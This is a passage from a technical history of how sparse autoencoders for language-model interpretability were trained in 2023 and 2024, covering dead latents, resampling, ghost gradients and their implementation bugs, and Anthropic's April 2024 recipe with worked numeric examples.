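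The explanation depends on the bias b_dec, which the SAE subtracts from its input. Suppose a neuron's output stays close to 0 while its entry in b_dec is 0.1. The encoder then receives about −0.1 from that neuron on every token. If a latent has an encoder weight of 2 on that neuron, this adds about −0.2 to its pre-activation, just as lowering its encoder bias by 0.2 would.

Gradient descent builds up this second bias even if the neuron carries no information. Whenever a useless latent fires, firing less would have lowered the loss, so the update lowers the latent's encoder bias and moves each encoder weight in the direction opposite to the sign of its input. The example neuron's input is −0.1, so its weight goes up. For neurons whose outputs vary, the same pressure drives the weights towards zero. All useless latents receive the same constant inputs, so their encoder rows end up alike. Their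 decoder vectors never learn a useful direction and look random.

This would also explain why the direction is consistent across seeds. The transformer's activations affect which neurons are weakly active and the final value of b_dec far more than the SAE's starting weights do. If so, Nanda was right that the direction reflects something in the transformer, but the direction has no interpretable meaning.

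Some of his observations fit this explanation less well. He had reported that the direction was not concentrated on a few neurons and was unrelated to the average MLP activation. The explanation could still hold if there are dozens or hundreds of weakly active neurons and they contribute little to the average. The direct test would be to train an SAE without subtracting b_dec and see whether the shared direction disappears. The Anthropic researchers write that they confirmed some implications on larger models, but do not describe that test.

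If they are right, removing the shared direction does not fix the underlying problem, as Nanda's failed attempt suggests. They attributed that problem to the L1 penalty, which kills latents before the latents learn a useful direction. By then they were already trying another fix, an extra loss term called ghost gradients.

### Conmy's ranking

Conmy used the same gelu-1l model as Nanda and ranked the training choices in this order: width, resampling, learning-rate warmup, learning rate and shuffling. He called the ranking a best guess and published it quickly, without polishing the plots or trying to disprove his findings.

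The evidence comes from one small model and two metrics, L0 and loss recovered. He did not test interpretability, although he considers it more important than either metric. Most runs lasted about 60,000 steps with batches of 4,096, or 245 million tokens, about 3% of what Anthropic used. He stopped many of them early because he had not yet decided to write up the results. L0 and loss recovered had generally levelled off by then, so he doubts that longer runs would change the order.

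The missing interpretability test is the more serious gap. At layer 3 of Pythia-70m, Marks and Mueller's narrower SAEs recovered 90% of the loss and their wider ones only 77%. Marks thought the wider SAEs had more interpretable latents, though he found it hard to tell. He suspected that the narrower SAEs scored well because of uninterpretable latents that fired very often. Someone later switched off the 2,041 most frequent latents in the narrower layer 3 SAE. Its L0 fell from 175 to just under 40, and it then recovered 78% of the loss, almost the same as the wider SAE at a similar L0.

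Conmy's argument for prioritizing width relies largely on a chart by Bricken and colleagues that shows wider SAEs recovering more loss at a given L0. Their main SAE was narrow and recovered about 79% of the loss, which Conmy thought was too little to base interpretability work on. His own SAEs had 32 or 64 latents per neuron.

**Resampling.** Conmy resampled at 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps, so a run that ended at 60,000 had only two rounds. Loss recovered rose sharply after each round. L0 did too, but it soon fell back to slightly above its earlier level. On several SAEs of width 131K, he compared a close version of Anthropic's procedure with fresh random weights. The random weights lowered L0 slightly but reduced loss recovered much more. Bricken and colleagues had also reported that random weights did worse, but without data, and Conmy's plots support them. The plots also make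 Nanda's explanation for the large cluster of rare features he found more plausible, although Conmy did not measure such clusters.

The timing of the last resampling may also matter. Marks and Mueller resampled every 30,000 steps, with the last resampling at step 90,000 of 100,000. Newly resampled latents tend to fire very often at first, and Marks and Mueller speculated, with very low confidence, that the remaining 10,000 steps were too few for the latents to settle. That could explain the frequent latents in their narrower SAEs.

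**Warmup.** The Anthropic appendix does not mention warmup. Conmy started training at a tenth of the normal learning rate and raised it to the full value over 1,000 steps, then repeated this after each resampling. This raised the loss recovered at both widths, though less than the choice of resampling method did. The runs without warmup had trained for longer, which should have favoured them. But he only compared using warmup both at the start and after resampling with using none, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the warmup after resampling.

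**Learning rate.** Latents died more slowly at lower learning rates, but those runs seemed likely to end with a higher L0 without recovering more loss. Conmy therefore chose 0.0012, slightly above the 0.001 he says Anthropic used, though he had little confidence in this choice. His low-rate runs ended very early, so they don't contradict Bricken and colleagues, who preferred lower rates only for long runs.

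### Why warmup helps after a reset

The way Adam computes its steps suggests why warmup helps, though Conmy does not give a reason. Each step is the learning rate times Adam's running average of the gradient, divided by the square root of its running average of the squared gradient. With the usual settings, the first average keeps 90% of its old value at each step and the second keeps 99.9%, so after a reset to zero, the first recovers within a few dozen steps while the second takes thousands.

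Take a weight with a steady gradient g. Once both averages have settled, the ratio is 1 and the weight moves by exactly the learning rate. On the first step after a reset, the averages are 0.1g and 0.001g², which gives a ratio of

0.1 / √0.001 ≈ 3.2

Adam keeps two running averages that start at zero, and it corrects for this at the start of training using a counter of the steps taken so far. The resampling code in *sparse-dictionary-learning*, for example, resets the two averages to zero but not the counter, so the correction no longer has any effect. The step size climbs to about 6.6 times normal after a dozen steps, then slowly falls. The first ten steps together move the weight as far as 55 normal ones.

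A few such oversized steps could silence a revived latent again, because it fires only weakly and the L1 penalty pushes its activation down by the same amount whenever it fires. A reset exaggerates this kind of steady gradient. At a tenth of the learning rate, the first ten steps add up to five or six normal ones instead of 55.

The correction does work at the start of training, but the first step still moves every weight by the full learning rate based on a single batch. Marks and Mueller fixed this problem with a short warmup, though they published no comparison with a run that lacked it. Conmy credits Marks with implementing the same periodic warmup at the same time as he did, but Marks writes in the comments on his own post that he had used warmup only at the start, and added it after resampling once he had read Conmy's suggestion.

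### The shuffling result

Shuffling came last because leaving it out did no visible harm. Bricken and colleagues had told Nanda that it was important not to put tokens from the same prompt in the same batch. He could not store 2 billion activations, so he filled a buffer from 1.5 million prompts, drew shuffled batches from it, and refilled it whenever it was half empty. Neither he nor Bricken and colleagues published a comparison with unshuffled data.

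Neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style, so a batch drawn from a few texts carries less information and should behave like a smaller one. Conmy's shuffled buffer held 524,288 tokens, or about 4,096 prompts of 128 tokens, so an average batch had about one token per prompt. Without shuffling, the same batch would hold about 32 whole prompts. He expected this to make training much worse, but three unshuffled SAEs beat the shuffled ones that used his best settings for everything else, even though the unshuffled SAEs had trained for fewer steps.

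He checked that his test data did not overlap with his training data, and found no error that would explain the result. One possible reason is that the model has only one layer, so its activations may depend mostly on the current token and little on the surrounding text. Neighbouring tokens would then be less alike than in a deeper model. Three runs is also a small sample. In an early result on another model, Conmy could not tell whether shuffling helped or hurt, and he did not recommend dropping it.

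## January to March 2024: ghost gradients adopted and abandoned

Resampling revives dead latents only a few times in a run, and each round sharply raises the loss. In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton at Anthropic proposed a replacement called ghost gradients, or ghost grads, which adds a term to the loss that gives dead latents a gradient at every training step. People training sparse autoencoders outside Anthropic adopted it almost immediately. In March, Anthropic's team reported that it no longer saw a meaningful benefit from the method.

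### The January algorithm

Ghost gradients run the dead latents a second time with a function that, unlike the ReLU, is never flat, and train them to fit what the living latents fail to reconstruct:

1. Run the SAE as usual and keep the residual, r = x − x̂, and its squared error.
2. Find the latents that have not fired on the last 2 million tokens. Run only these, with an exponential in place of the ReLU.
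3. Multiply their combined output o by a factor γ that makes it half as long as the residual.
4. Compute the squared error between this scaled output and the residual.
5. Multiply that error by a factor c that makes it equal to the ordinary reconstruction error.
6. Add the result to the loss.

If z_i is the pre-activation of dead latent i and d_i its decoder vector, the extra term is

L_ghost = c ‖γo − r‖², where o = Σ exp(z_i) d_i

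The exponential is always positive and always rising, so a dead latent contributes more to o as its pre-activation increases. Because the output is scaled to half the residual's length, lengthening it should reduce the error, so the gradient should push dead latents to become more active. Jermyn and Templeton write only that the gradient "tends" to work this way. Their caution is justified, because an output of this length is too short only if it points within 60 degrees of the residual. At wider angles, shortening it would reduce the error more.

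Both γ and c depend on the SAE's weights, but the gradient calculation must treat them as fixed numbers. If γ could vary, the output would stay at half the residual's length however active the dead latents were, so making them all more active together would not reduce the loss. If c could vary, the extra term would always equal the ordinary error, and the dead latents would get no gradient from it.

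Jermyn and Templeton state that γ is constant. For step 5, they mention holding the ordinary reconstruction loss constant, but not the ghost error it is divided by. Following their wording literally would produce a term that has no effect on dead latents. They also don't specify whether the residual in step 4 is constant. If it isn't, the extra term changes the living latents too. Their stated aim was to push the dead latents towards the residual, which suggests that they held it constant.

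### One pass with numbers

In the three-latent example from the first chapter, x = (1.2, 1.6) and the SAE returns (0.9, 1.2). The residual is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. Suppose latents 1 and 2, with pre-activations −0.3 and −0.4, have been silent for 2 million tokens.

- The exponential gives them activations of 0.741 and 0.670. Their decoder vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so o = (0.741, 0.670), with a length of almost exactly 1.
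- Half the residual's length is 0.25, so γ is about 0.25 and the scaled output is (0.185, 0.168).
- This falls short of the residual by (0.115, 0.232), a squared error of 0.067.
- To bring 0.067 up to 0.25, c must be about 3.73.

The gradients on the two encoder biases are −0.158 and −0.290, where the ordinary loss gave exactly zero. Latent 2 has the larger gradient because the output falls further short in its direction. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the encoder weights and biases raises the two pre-activations to about −0.22 and −0.25. A few more steps would make both latents active again. Their decoder vectors also turn towards the residual.

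In this case, though, reviving the dead latents would not help. Latent 3 already points in the right direction, and the residual exists only because the L1 penalty keeps its activation at 1.5 instead of 2. If a second latent had the same direction, the loss would still be lowest when the two activations added up to 1.5. Residuals from a real model also contain features that no latent represents yet, and ghost gradients help only to the extent that dead latents learn to represent those features.

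### What Anthropic claimed for the method

Jermyn and Templeton reported that SAEs trained with ghost gradients had very few dead latents, often none, and did as well as or better than resampled SAEs with the same number of living latents. They gave no numbers for either claim, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the update like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The evidence was therefore no stronger than in the October 2023 appendix.

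Ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute needed to train an SAE. The argument for using them anyway was that wider SAEs lose a larger share of their latents, easily more than half in very large ones, even with resampling. If resampling leaves exactly half the latents dead, an SAE half as wide trained with ghost gradients has as many living latents and takes the same compute. If resampling leaves more than half dead, ghost gradients can produce the same number of living latents with less compute.

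### Bloom's release and the misplaced ReLU

Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, published at the start of February, seemed to confirm the claim. A week earlier, he had needed 20 hours, 1 billion tokens and three rounds of resampling to train one SAE with 50,000 latents. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, he reported training one with 25,000 latents in 3 hours on 300 million tokens, with similar variance explained, L0 and cross-entropy loss. He put ghost gradients first among the three changes that had helped most, along with learning-rate warmup and initializing b_dec at the geometric median.

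Within a day, someone pointed out an error in the code. Bloom had kept the ReLU and applied the exponential to its output. A dead latent's pre-activation is negative, so the ReLU turns it into 0 and the exponential turns that into 1. In the example above, latents 1 and 2 would both have an activation of 1, even after a small change to their encoder weights. Those weights therefore get no gradient, which is the problem ghost gradients were meant to solve. The decoder vectors still get one, so they would have turned towards the residual while the latents came no closer to firing.

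Bloom ran ablation tests and worked out why he had missed the fault. He had halved the number of latents when he added ghost gradients, and a smaller SAE has fewer dead latents anyway, but he credited ghost gradients for the drop. All latents were alive from layer 6 upwards, but 14% to 20% were dead in each of the first four layers, which in hindsight was a warning sign. He found that a correct version did reduce dead latents, but he published no figures for it.

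The speed-up can also be explained without ghost gradients. The compute needed to train an SAE grows roughly with its width times the number of tokens. Bloom halved the width and cut the tokens to 30%, which reduces the compute to 15% and a 20-hour run to 3 hours. He originally argued that ghost gradients had made such a small, short run possible, but the run had succeeded with a version of them that could not revive latents. Warmup or the new starting bias may have made it possible instead, or the earlier runs may have been larger than necessary. Bloom had seen warmup help on its own before he added ghost gradients, but had not tested the two together. He also thought the mean might work as well as the geometric median for the starting bias.

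His post adds corrections in notes at the top but keeps the original ranking, so a reader who skips the notes still sees ghost gradients listed first.

*A note on ghost grads* reports that other trainers made a different mistake, seen in a couple of independent implementations. They added the decoder bias b_dec to the dead latents' output, as the ordinary forward pass does. But the reconstruction x̂ already includes b_dec, so the bias has already been subtracted from the residual. Suppose b_dec is (0.5, 0.5) and the residual is (0.3, 0.4). Ignoring scaling, the dead latents should learn to produce (0.3, 0.4). With the bias added, they would learn to produce (−0.2, −0.1), which points in almost the opposite direction.

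### February: Anthropic finds its own bug

Anthropic's code also had a bug. It marked every latent as dead for the first K steps of training, so the extra loss term applied to all of them. Tom Conerly reported the bug in Anthropic's February update and said that, surprisingly, removing it made training loss worse. He compared the sum of reconstruction error and L1 penalty, without the ghost term, so the buggy version had done better on the SAE's real objective. He did not report K or the size of the difference.

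The January results probably came from that code, in which case the published algorithm did not produce them. Someone outside Anthropic who implemented the January description exactly would then have got a weaker method than the one Anthropic used.

Conerly also reported that ghost gradients were a big improvement on one-layer models but had made little difference in initial experiments on larger models. The team did not know whether the method would help on larger models once other settings had changed, and could not explain well why or when it worked. This weakened the January argument, which was based on very large SAEs, because larger models are likely to need SAEs of that size.

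### March: the benefit disappears

A month later, Anthropic withdrew the recommendation. The team had made other changes to its training process, including bug fixes, that lowered the training loss. With these changes, ghost gradients no longer brought a meaningful improvement, and neither did two items from the February update, pruning and a change to Adam's beta1 setting. The team maintained that all three had improved the process it used at the time. It promised to publish the new changes after more checks.

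Readers knew for a month that ghost gradients had been replaced, but Anthropic did not describe the new recipe until its April update. The recipe changed the sparsity penalty, the initial weights and the way λ rises during training, among other things. It used neither resampling nor ghost gradients because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training and neither method had lowered the loss.

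The January and March reports could therefore both be right. A method that revives dead latents can add only as much capacity as those latents provide. If half of the latents are dead, reviving them could double the number in use, but if 1% are dead, it can add only about 1%. The March result shows that Anthropic had found a way to stop latents from dying, and is not evidence that ghost gradients fail to revive them.

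The team also changed when it counted a latent as dead, from 2 million tokens without firing in January to 10 million samples in April. This makes the two death rates hard to compare, but it could not by itself explain why the loss stopped improving.

Anthropic had not run an ablation for every decision, so it could not identify which new setting had made ghost gradients redundant. Another group could drop ghost gradients with some confidence if it adopted the whole April recipe, but a group that added only parts of that recipe to its own had no basis for deciding whether to drop them.

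### Google DeepMind's comparison

Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reported a more careful test in April 2024. Senthooran Rajamanoharan trained SAEs on the MLP activations of gelu-1l, the one-layer model that Nanda and Conmy had used, and compared no treatment, resampling, the original ghost gradients and a modified version of them. For each, he plotted loss recovered against L0, which is fairer than comparing single runs because a method can look better just by using more latents per token.

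The original ghost gradients kept latents alive and beat standard training, but typically did worse than resampling. The size of the gap appears only in the plots.

Rajamanoharan looked for the reason by differentiating the extra loss term. Step 3 fixes the length of the dead latents' combined output, so the fewer there are, the larger each one's share. If 1,000 latents are dead and point in similar directions, each supplies about a thousandth of the output, whereas a single dead latent would supply all of it and receive an update about 1,000 times larger. He saw no reason why the update needed to revive one latent should depend on how many others were dead.

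To fix this, Rajamanoharan multiplied the extra term by the fraction of latents that are dead. In the example, that fraction is 0.1 with 1,000 dead latents and 0.0001 with one, which cancels the difference. The correction is only rough, because if the dead latents' decoder vectors are at right angles, each one's update falls with the square root of their number, and multiplying by the fraction overcorrects. He expected that a more principled fix existed. The change still clearly improved the results on gelu-1l and brought them fairly close to those from resampling.

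The same analysis suggests that Anthropic's bug helped because it partly compensated for a flaw in the method. Rajamanoharan reproduced the bug on purpose by treating every latent as dead for the first K steps, varying K from 0 to 100,000, with 4,096 activations per step. Results on gelu-1l's MLP outputs improved steadily as K grew with the original loss, but K made little difference with the rescaled loss. He conjectured that marking every latent as dead spreads the fixed output across all of them and so weakens the oversized push on each one.

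He also found that step 5 was unnecessary, since dropping the factor c while keeping the multiplication by the dead fraction had little effect. Anthropic had published the factor without a test. It was apparently meant to give badly reconstructed inputs more weight, but the squared error in step 4 already does that.

Google DeepMind repeated many of these runs on larger models, up to Pythia-2.8B. Both modified versions consistently beat the original and performed about as well as resampling, especially with L0 between 20 and 100. The results varied by site, with resampling doing comparatively better on the activations inside the MLP and ghost gradients on the MLP's output. This puzzled Rajamanoharan, because the output is a linear transformation of those activations plus a constant. He suspected that he had not tuned the settings enough at each site, in which case tuning would explain part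 of the difference between methods.

The replication does not flatly contradict Anthropic's January claim, because the two tests differed. Anthropic compared SAEs with equal numbers of living latents and probably had the bug in its code, while Google DeepMind compared loss recovered at a given L0 and ran the method as published. A footnote in the DeepMind post describes step 3 as scaling the output to half the length of the input activation, not of the residual. This is probably a slip in the text, since Rajamanoharan found that the method kept latents alive. A good SAE's residual is much shorter than its input, so an output scaled to the input would usually be too long, and the gradient would push dead latents further down.

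Training occasionally diverged when a latent marked as dead fired strongly. Ghost gradients apply an exponential to such latents, which turns an ordinary pre-activation of 10 into about 22,000. Rajamanoharan capped the exponential at 1 for positive inputs, which changes nothing for truly dead latents, and the divergence stopped. It had been more common when he treated all latents as dead at the start of training, as Anthropic's bug did, so the bug may have carried the same risk.

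Ghost gradients also added less overhead than Anthropic had estimated. Each update took 50% longer because the decoder had to run twice, but total training time rose by at most 25% because much of it was spent preparing data. At 25% overhead, and if training time grows in proportion to width, an SAE with ghost gradients could be 20% narrower than one with resampling and take the same time to train. If it had no dead latents, it would have as many live latents as the wider SAE once resampling left 20% of that SAE's latents dead. Turning ghost gradients off partway through training did little harm, so doing this could reduce the overhead further.

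None of this persuaded Google DeepMind to switch from resampling as its default. The team noted that the work did not meet its bar for a paper and that some of the conclusions might be wrong. OpenAI's AuxK auxiliary loss, published later in 2024, kept the underlying idea, and Anthropic described AuxK as a variant of ghost gradients.

### When one change alters the effect of another

Bloom changed at least five things between his slow runs and his fast one: ghost gradients, warmup, the starting bias, the width and the number of tokens. Undoing each change in turn would have taken five more runs per layer and would have exposed the faulty ghost gradients at once. But it wouldn't have shown how much a working version would help. At layer 6 and above, no latents were dead at a width of 25,000 even with the broken code, so a correct version could not have reduced the number of dead latents. At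 50,000 latents, the same comparison might have shown a large effect.

When Google DeepMind tested other items from Anthropic's February list, it found that the effect of removing the subtraction of the decoder bias, b_dec, before the encoder depended on Adam's beta1. This setting controls how much of the running average of past gradients carries over to the next step, and at zero only the current gradient counts towards that average. Removing the subtraction made results slightly worse when beta1 was 0.99 but made almost no difference when it was zero. An SAE can represent the same functions with or without the subtraction, so the choice matters only because it changes how training proceeds, which also depends on beta1. Two teams could each run a proper ablation of the subtraction and reach different conclusions because they had set beta1 differently.

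Google DeepMind set beta1 to zero by default because it found that this often helped and never hurt, though it knew that Anthropic no longer saw a difference. Anthropic's April recipe uses the usual value, 0.9.

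## April 2024: the decoder norm constraint is dropped

In Anthropic's April 2024 update, Tom Conerly and four colleagues described the training recipe that made ghost gradients redundant. They aimed to lower the training loss, though they acknowledge that a low loss is not the ultimate goal. They believe the most important change was removing the requirement that decoder vectors have length one.

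### The recipe

For an activation with n entries and an SAE with m latents, the new SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

and training lowers the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

where d_i is the decoder vector of latent i. The 2023 penalty added up the activations. This one first multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector. The encoder also no longer subtracts b_dec from its input.

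The post specifies most of the other settings:

- Initial weights: every decoder vector starts in a random direction with the same length, somewhere between 0.05 and 1. The team admits that it chose this length in an unprincipled way and suggests 0.1 for most cases. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent's encoder row equals its decoder vector, but training can then pull the two apart. Both biases start at zero.
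- Data: the team shuffles the activations and multiplies them by one constant, which gives them an average length of √n.
- L1 coefficient: λ rises in a straight line from zero to its final value, 5 by default, over the first 5% of training steps.
- Learning rate: 0.00005 by default, falling in a straight line to zero over the last 20% of steps.
- Optimizer: Adam with beta1 at 0.9 and beta2 at 0.999. If the gradient for all weights together is longer than 1, the trainer shortens it to 1, which is called gradient clipping.
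- Length of the run: 200,000 steps by default, with batches of 2,048 or 4,096.

### Why decoder length stops mattering

In the three-latent example, making the third latent's decoder vector ten times longer and its activation ten times smaller cut the 2023 penalty from 1.5 to 0.15. The new penalty multiplies the activation of 0.15 by the length of (6, 8), which is 10, so the penalty is still 1.5 and the loss is still 1.75. Rescaling by any positive factor c leaves the penalty unchanged, because (f_i / c) × (c‖d_i‖) = f_i‖d_i‖. The optimizer can no longer lower the loss this way, so the decoder norm constraint is not needed to prevent it.

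A trained SAE of this kind can also be converted exactly into one with decoder vectors of length one. The conversion multiplies each latent's encoder row and encoder bias by ‖d_i‖ and divides its decoder vector d_i by ‖d_i‖. Because ReLU(cz) equals c × ReLU(z) for positive c, the latent's activation is also multiplied by ‖d_i‖, so the latent adds the same vector to the reconstruction as before. Anthropic makes this conversion after training to keep its analysis code simple.

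The plain L1 penalty of the converted SAE equals the norm-weighted penalty of the original. Conversely, an SAE with unit-length decoder vectors already fits the new equations, with every ‖d_i‖ equal to 1. Dropping the subtraction of b_dec doesn't change what the encoder can compute. So for the same data and the same λ, the constrained and free versions have the same minimum loss, the same best reconstructions and the same shrinkage, which the April post still lists as a problem to solve. If free decoder vectors give better SAEs, the gain has to come from the path the optimizer takes.

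### How the optimizer's path changes

In the example that caused trouble for Adam in 2023, the old recipe had to project away a gradient of (−0.9, −1.2) on the third latent's decoder vector. The new penalty adds the gradient λ f_i d_i / ‖d_i‖, which here is 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2). The two gradients cancel, so the vector stays where it is without projection or rescaling.

The starting length of the decoder vectors also matters, because Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the weight's size. With n = 512, a decoder vector of length 0.1 has entries of about 0.0044, so a step of 0.00005 changes each by about 1%. The same step changes the entries of a vector of length one, which are ten times larger, by about 0.1%. Short vectors can therefore turn quickly at the start and more slowly once they have grown. A constrained SAE might get the same benefit from a higher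 learning rate early in the run, but Anthropic published no comparison of the two.

If the encoder and decoder are initialized with independent random weights, a latent may detect one direction and write an unrelated or even opposite one. About half of such latents make the reconstruction worse when they fire, and the first updates make them less likely to fire. If the encoder is instead initialized as the transpose of the decoder, each latent fires only on inputs that point partly in its decoder direction, so its output points partly towards the input.

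All these small contributions add up, however. With random directions of length ρ and biases at zero, about half the latents fire on any input, and the first reconstruction comes to roughly

x̂ ≈ ρ² × m / (2n) × x

For ρ = 0.1, n = 512 and m = 131,072, the first reconstruction is about 1.28 times the input, a fair copy before any training. For n = 4,096 and m = 4,194,304, it is about 5.1 times the input, and the squared error is about 17 times the error from outputting zero. Anthropic reports that the error at initialization grows with m and warns that this may cause problems in sufficiently wide SAEs. The post gives no formula for ρ, but the first reconstruction would match the input at ρ = √(2n/m), which falls from 1 at m = 2n to 0.05 at m = 800n, the same range of lengths the team used.

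The team suggests that better initialization might make gradient clipping unnecessary, so clipping is probably needed because of oversized gradients early in the run. A very large gradient affects Adam's average of squared gradients for thousands of steps, making every update too small during that time.

Raising λ from zero, or λ warmup, gives latents time to find a useful direction before the L1 penalty reaches full strength. Anthropic had concluded in February that the penalty kills latents before they learn one. The post doesn't explain the size of the effect, but the scaling of the data allows an estimate. At the start, the reconstruction error is at most about as long as the input, √n, unless the SAE overshoots, so a random direction captures a component of about 1. Raising a latent's contribution by a small amount ε then reduces the squared error by about 2ε and adds λε to the penalty.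 With λ at 5 from the first step, the added penalty is larger on most tokens. Raising the contribution lowers the loss only where the component exceeds 2.5, which is about one token in 160 if the components follow a bell curve. With warmup, λ stays below 2 for the first 4,000 of 200,000 steps, or 16 million activations at the larger batch size.

### Comparison with October 2023

| Choice | October 2023 | April 2024 |
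|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors | Length one, with gradient projection | Any length |
| Penalty on each latent | Activation | Activation times decoder length |
| λ during the run | No schedule mentioned | Rises from zero over the first 5% |
| Encoder input | x − b_dec | x |
| Start of b_dec | Geometric median | Zero |
| Start of the encoder | Random, independent of the decoder | Transpose of the decoder |
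| Scale of the data | Not in the appendix | Average length √n |
| Learning rate | Value not in the appendix | 0.00005 by default |
| Learning-rate decay | Tried, no gain | Over the last 20% |
| Gradient clipping | Not mentioned | At length 1 |
| Batch size and steps | 8,192; 1 million | 2,048 or 4,096; 200,000 by default |
| Dead latents | Resampled four times | Left alone |

The April post states nearly everything that the 2023 appendix left out, but it includes no ablations for any row. Anthropic thought some simplifications were probably possible. The team compared losses across several values of λ, widths, model sizes and sites. It generally welcomed changes that lowered the loss by at least 1% or simplified the recipe at about the same loss. It distrusted L0 as a measure because L0 could change a lot when little else did. In some cases, halving the width and doubling the length of the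 run changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

Two rows in the table reverse earlier advice. Bricken and colleagues had ranked the pre-encoder bias first among their changes, but the April setup dropped it six months later without explanation. Removing the bias also removes the constant input that, according to Anthropic's February account, gave useless latents a shared encoder direction. The April post reports that the 2023 setup often produced many dead or nearly identical latents at large widths, but not whether dropping the bias fixed this.

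Learning-rate decay, by contrast, was added to the recipe in April 2024 after showing no benefit in 2023. At a constant rate, the weights keep jittering around a good solution, and decay lets them settle. The 2023 run may have had less jitter to remove, because it was five times longer than the new default and the team had preferred low rates for long runs. A 1% improvement may also have been too small to count as a gain in 2023.

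### Under 1% dead, then 65%

Anthropic did nothing about dead latents because fewer than 1% were dead at the end of training. The post doesn't give the width of the autoencoders this figure describes, but it says the team had increased the width, m, to "single digit millions without issues".

A month later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the April method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream with λ at 5 and reported much higher shares of dead latents in the two wider ones:

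| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | About 2% | About 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | About 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | About 65% | About 11.7 million |

The definition of a dead latent doesn't explain the gap, because the paper and the April post both counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire over 10 million tokens. The 4-million-latent SAE is within the range that the April post described as free of issues. That description is compatible with the paper's share of dead latents if "issues" refers to the loss, which can keep falling while that share rises, because the number of live latents still grows. But the under-1% figure doesn't hold for SAEs of this width on a model of this size.

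Some of the latents counted as dead may just fire rarely. A wider SAE can learn rarer concepts, and a latent that fires on one token in 20 million has a 61% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. Templeton and colleagues still expected that better training could reduce the number of dead latents.

Initialization is one possible cause. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Sonnet's activations, but an outside reader calculated in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the widest SAE would have 2,833 latents per activation entry if Sonnet were built like GPT-3. By the formula above, decoder vectors of length 0.1 would then make the first reconstruction about 14 times as long as the input, and even a length of 0.05 would make it 3.5 times as long. The gradient would push down nearly every active latent at once, and some might never fire again. *Scaling Monosemanticity*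 doesn't report the starting length, so this is a guess.

The case for omitting resampling is also weaker at these widths, because reviving the dead latents in the widest SAE could nearly triple the number of latents in use. The paper reports no attempt to revive them.

### What each change contributed

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) comes closest to testing the new penalty. It compares two versions of Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Both versions had about 131,000 latents, were trained on activations from Gemma 2 9B, started with the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and raised λ over the first 10,000 steps. One version kept unit-length decoder vectors, the plain L1 penalty and resampling, and about 40% of its latents at layer 20 were still dead. The other let the decoder vectors vary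 in length, used the norm-weighted penalty, and avoided dead latents without resampling.

Both versions used the transposed start and λ warmup, so these can't account for the difference. Evidently they weren't enough on their own at layer 20 either. But the second version also started its decoder vectors at length 0.1 and let an auxiliary loss update its decoder, which the first version prevented. The test therefore supports Anthropic's belief but doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. It also didn't show a gain in quality, since the two versions had a similar trade-off between sparsity and the language model's loss.

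Holding decoder vectors at a fixed length does not by itself cause latents to die. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained SAEs with decoder vectors held at length one, but penalized the number of active latents instead of how strongly they activate. Few latents died, even without resampling, and later removing the constraint did not change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) resets decoder vectors to length one after every training step and adds an auxiliary loss for dead latents. At most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at any recorded checkpoint.

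Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder has the best evidence of any single item, though the evidence comes from a different kind of SAE. Gao and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small with SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, so they need no L1 penalty. It substantially lowered reconstruction error, and together with the AuxK loss it accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents.

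The April penalty and schedules don't guarantee few dead latents, and the relation between a latent's encoder and decoder weights seems to matter a great deal. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used the norm-weighted penalty, λ warmup and a late learning-rate decay, yet about 20% of the latents in their standard SAEs died at a width of only 4,096. Their runs were short, at 50 million tokens, their learning rate was six times Anthropic's default, and they don't say how they initialized the encoder. When they forced the inner product of each latent's encoder row and decoder vector to equal one throughout training, the share of dead latents fell to nearly zero. Tying the two completely also reduced dead latents, but it made reconstruction worse.

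In ablations by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, keeping the pre-encoder bias either made no difference or helped slightly, depending on the model, layer and site. They adopted λ warmup from Anthropic but published no comparison without it. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind published a test of learning-rate decay or clipping with this recipe.

The lower learning rate may also help explain why resampling was no longer needed. Conmy put Anthropic's 2023 rate at 0.001, 20 times the new default, and Bricken and colleagues had listed a high learning rate and a long training run among the causes of dead latents. The default run is also much shorter, at most 0.8 billion activations compared with 8.2 billion before. The shorter run is the less likely explanation, because DeepMind's SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens at a similarly low rate and didn't need resampling.

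*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), which applies SAEs to radiology images, drops both the length limit and the centring of inputs, and credits Anthropic's April post with showing that a lower loss is achievable without them. Anthropic had reported a lower loss only for the whole recipe, and had stated only a belief about the length limit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists fixed and free lengths as two options. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) still holds decoder vectors at length one and projects the gradient, as Anthropic did in 2023.

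## April to August 2024: Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders

Anthropic's April recipe simplified training but did not fix shrinkage. Between April and July 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published three designs that avoid it by separating whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires. Gated SAEs keep an L1 penalty but apply it only to whether a latent fires. TopK SAEs let a fixed number of latents fire per token and need no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own threshold and penalize the number of latents that exceed their thresholds.

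### Gated SAEs

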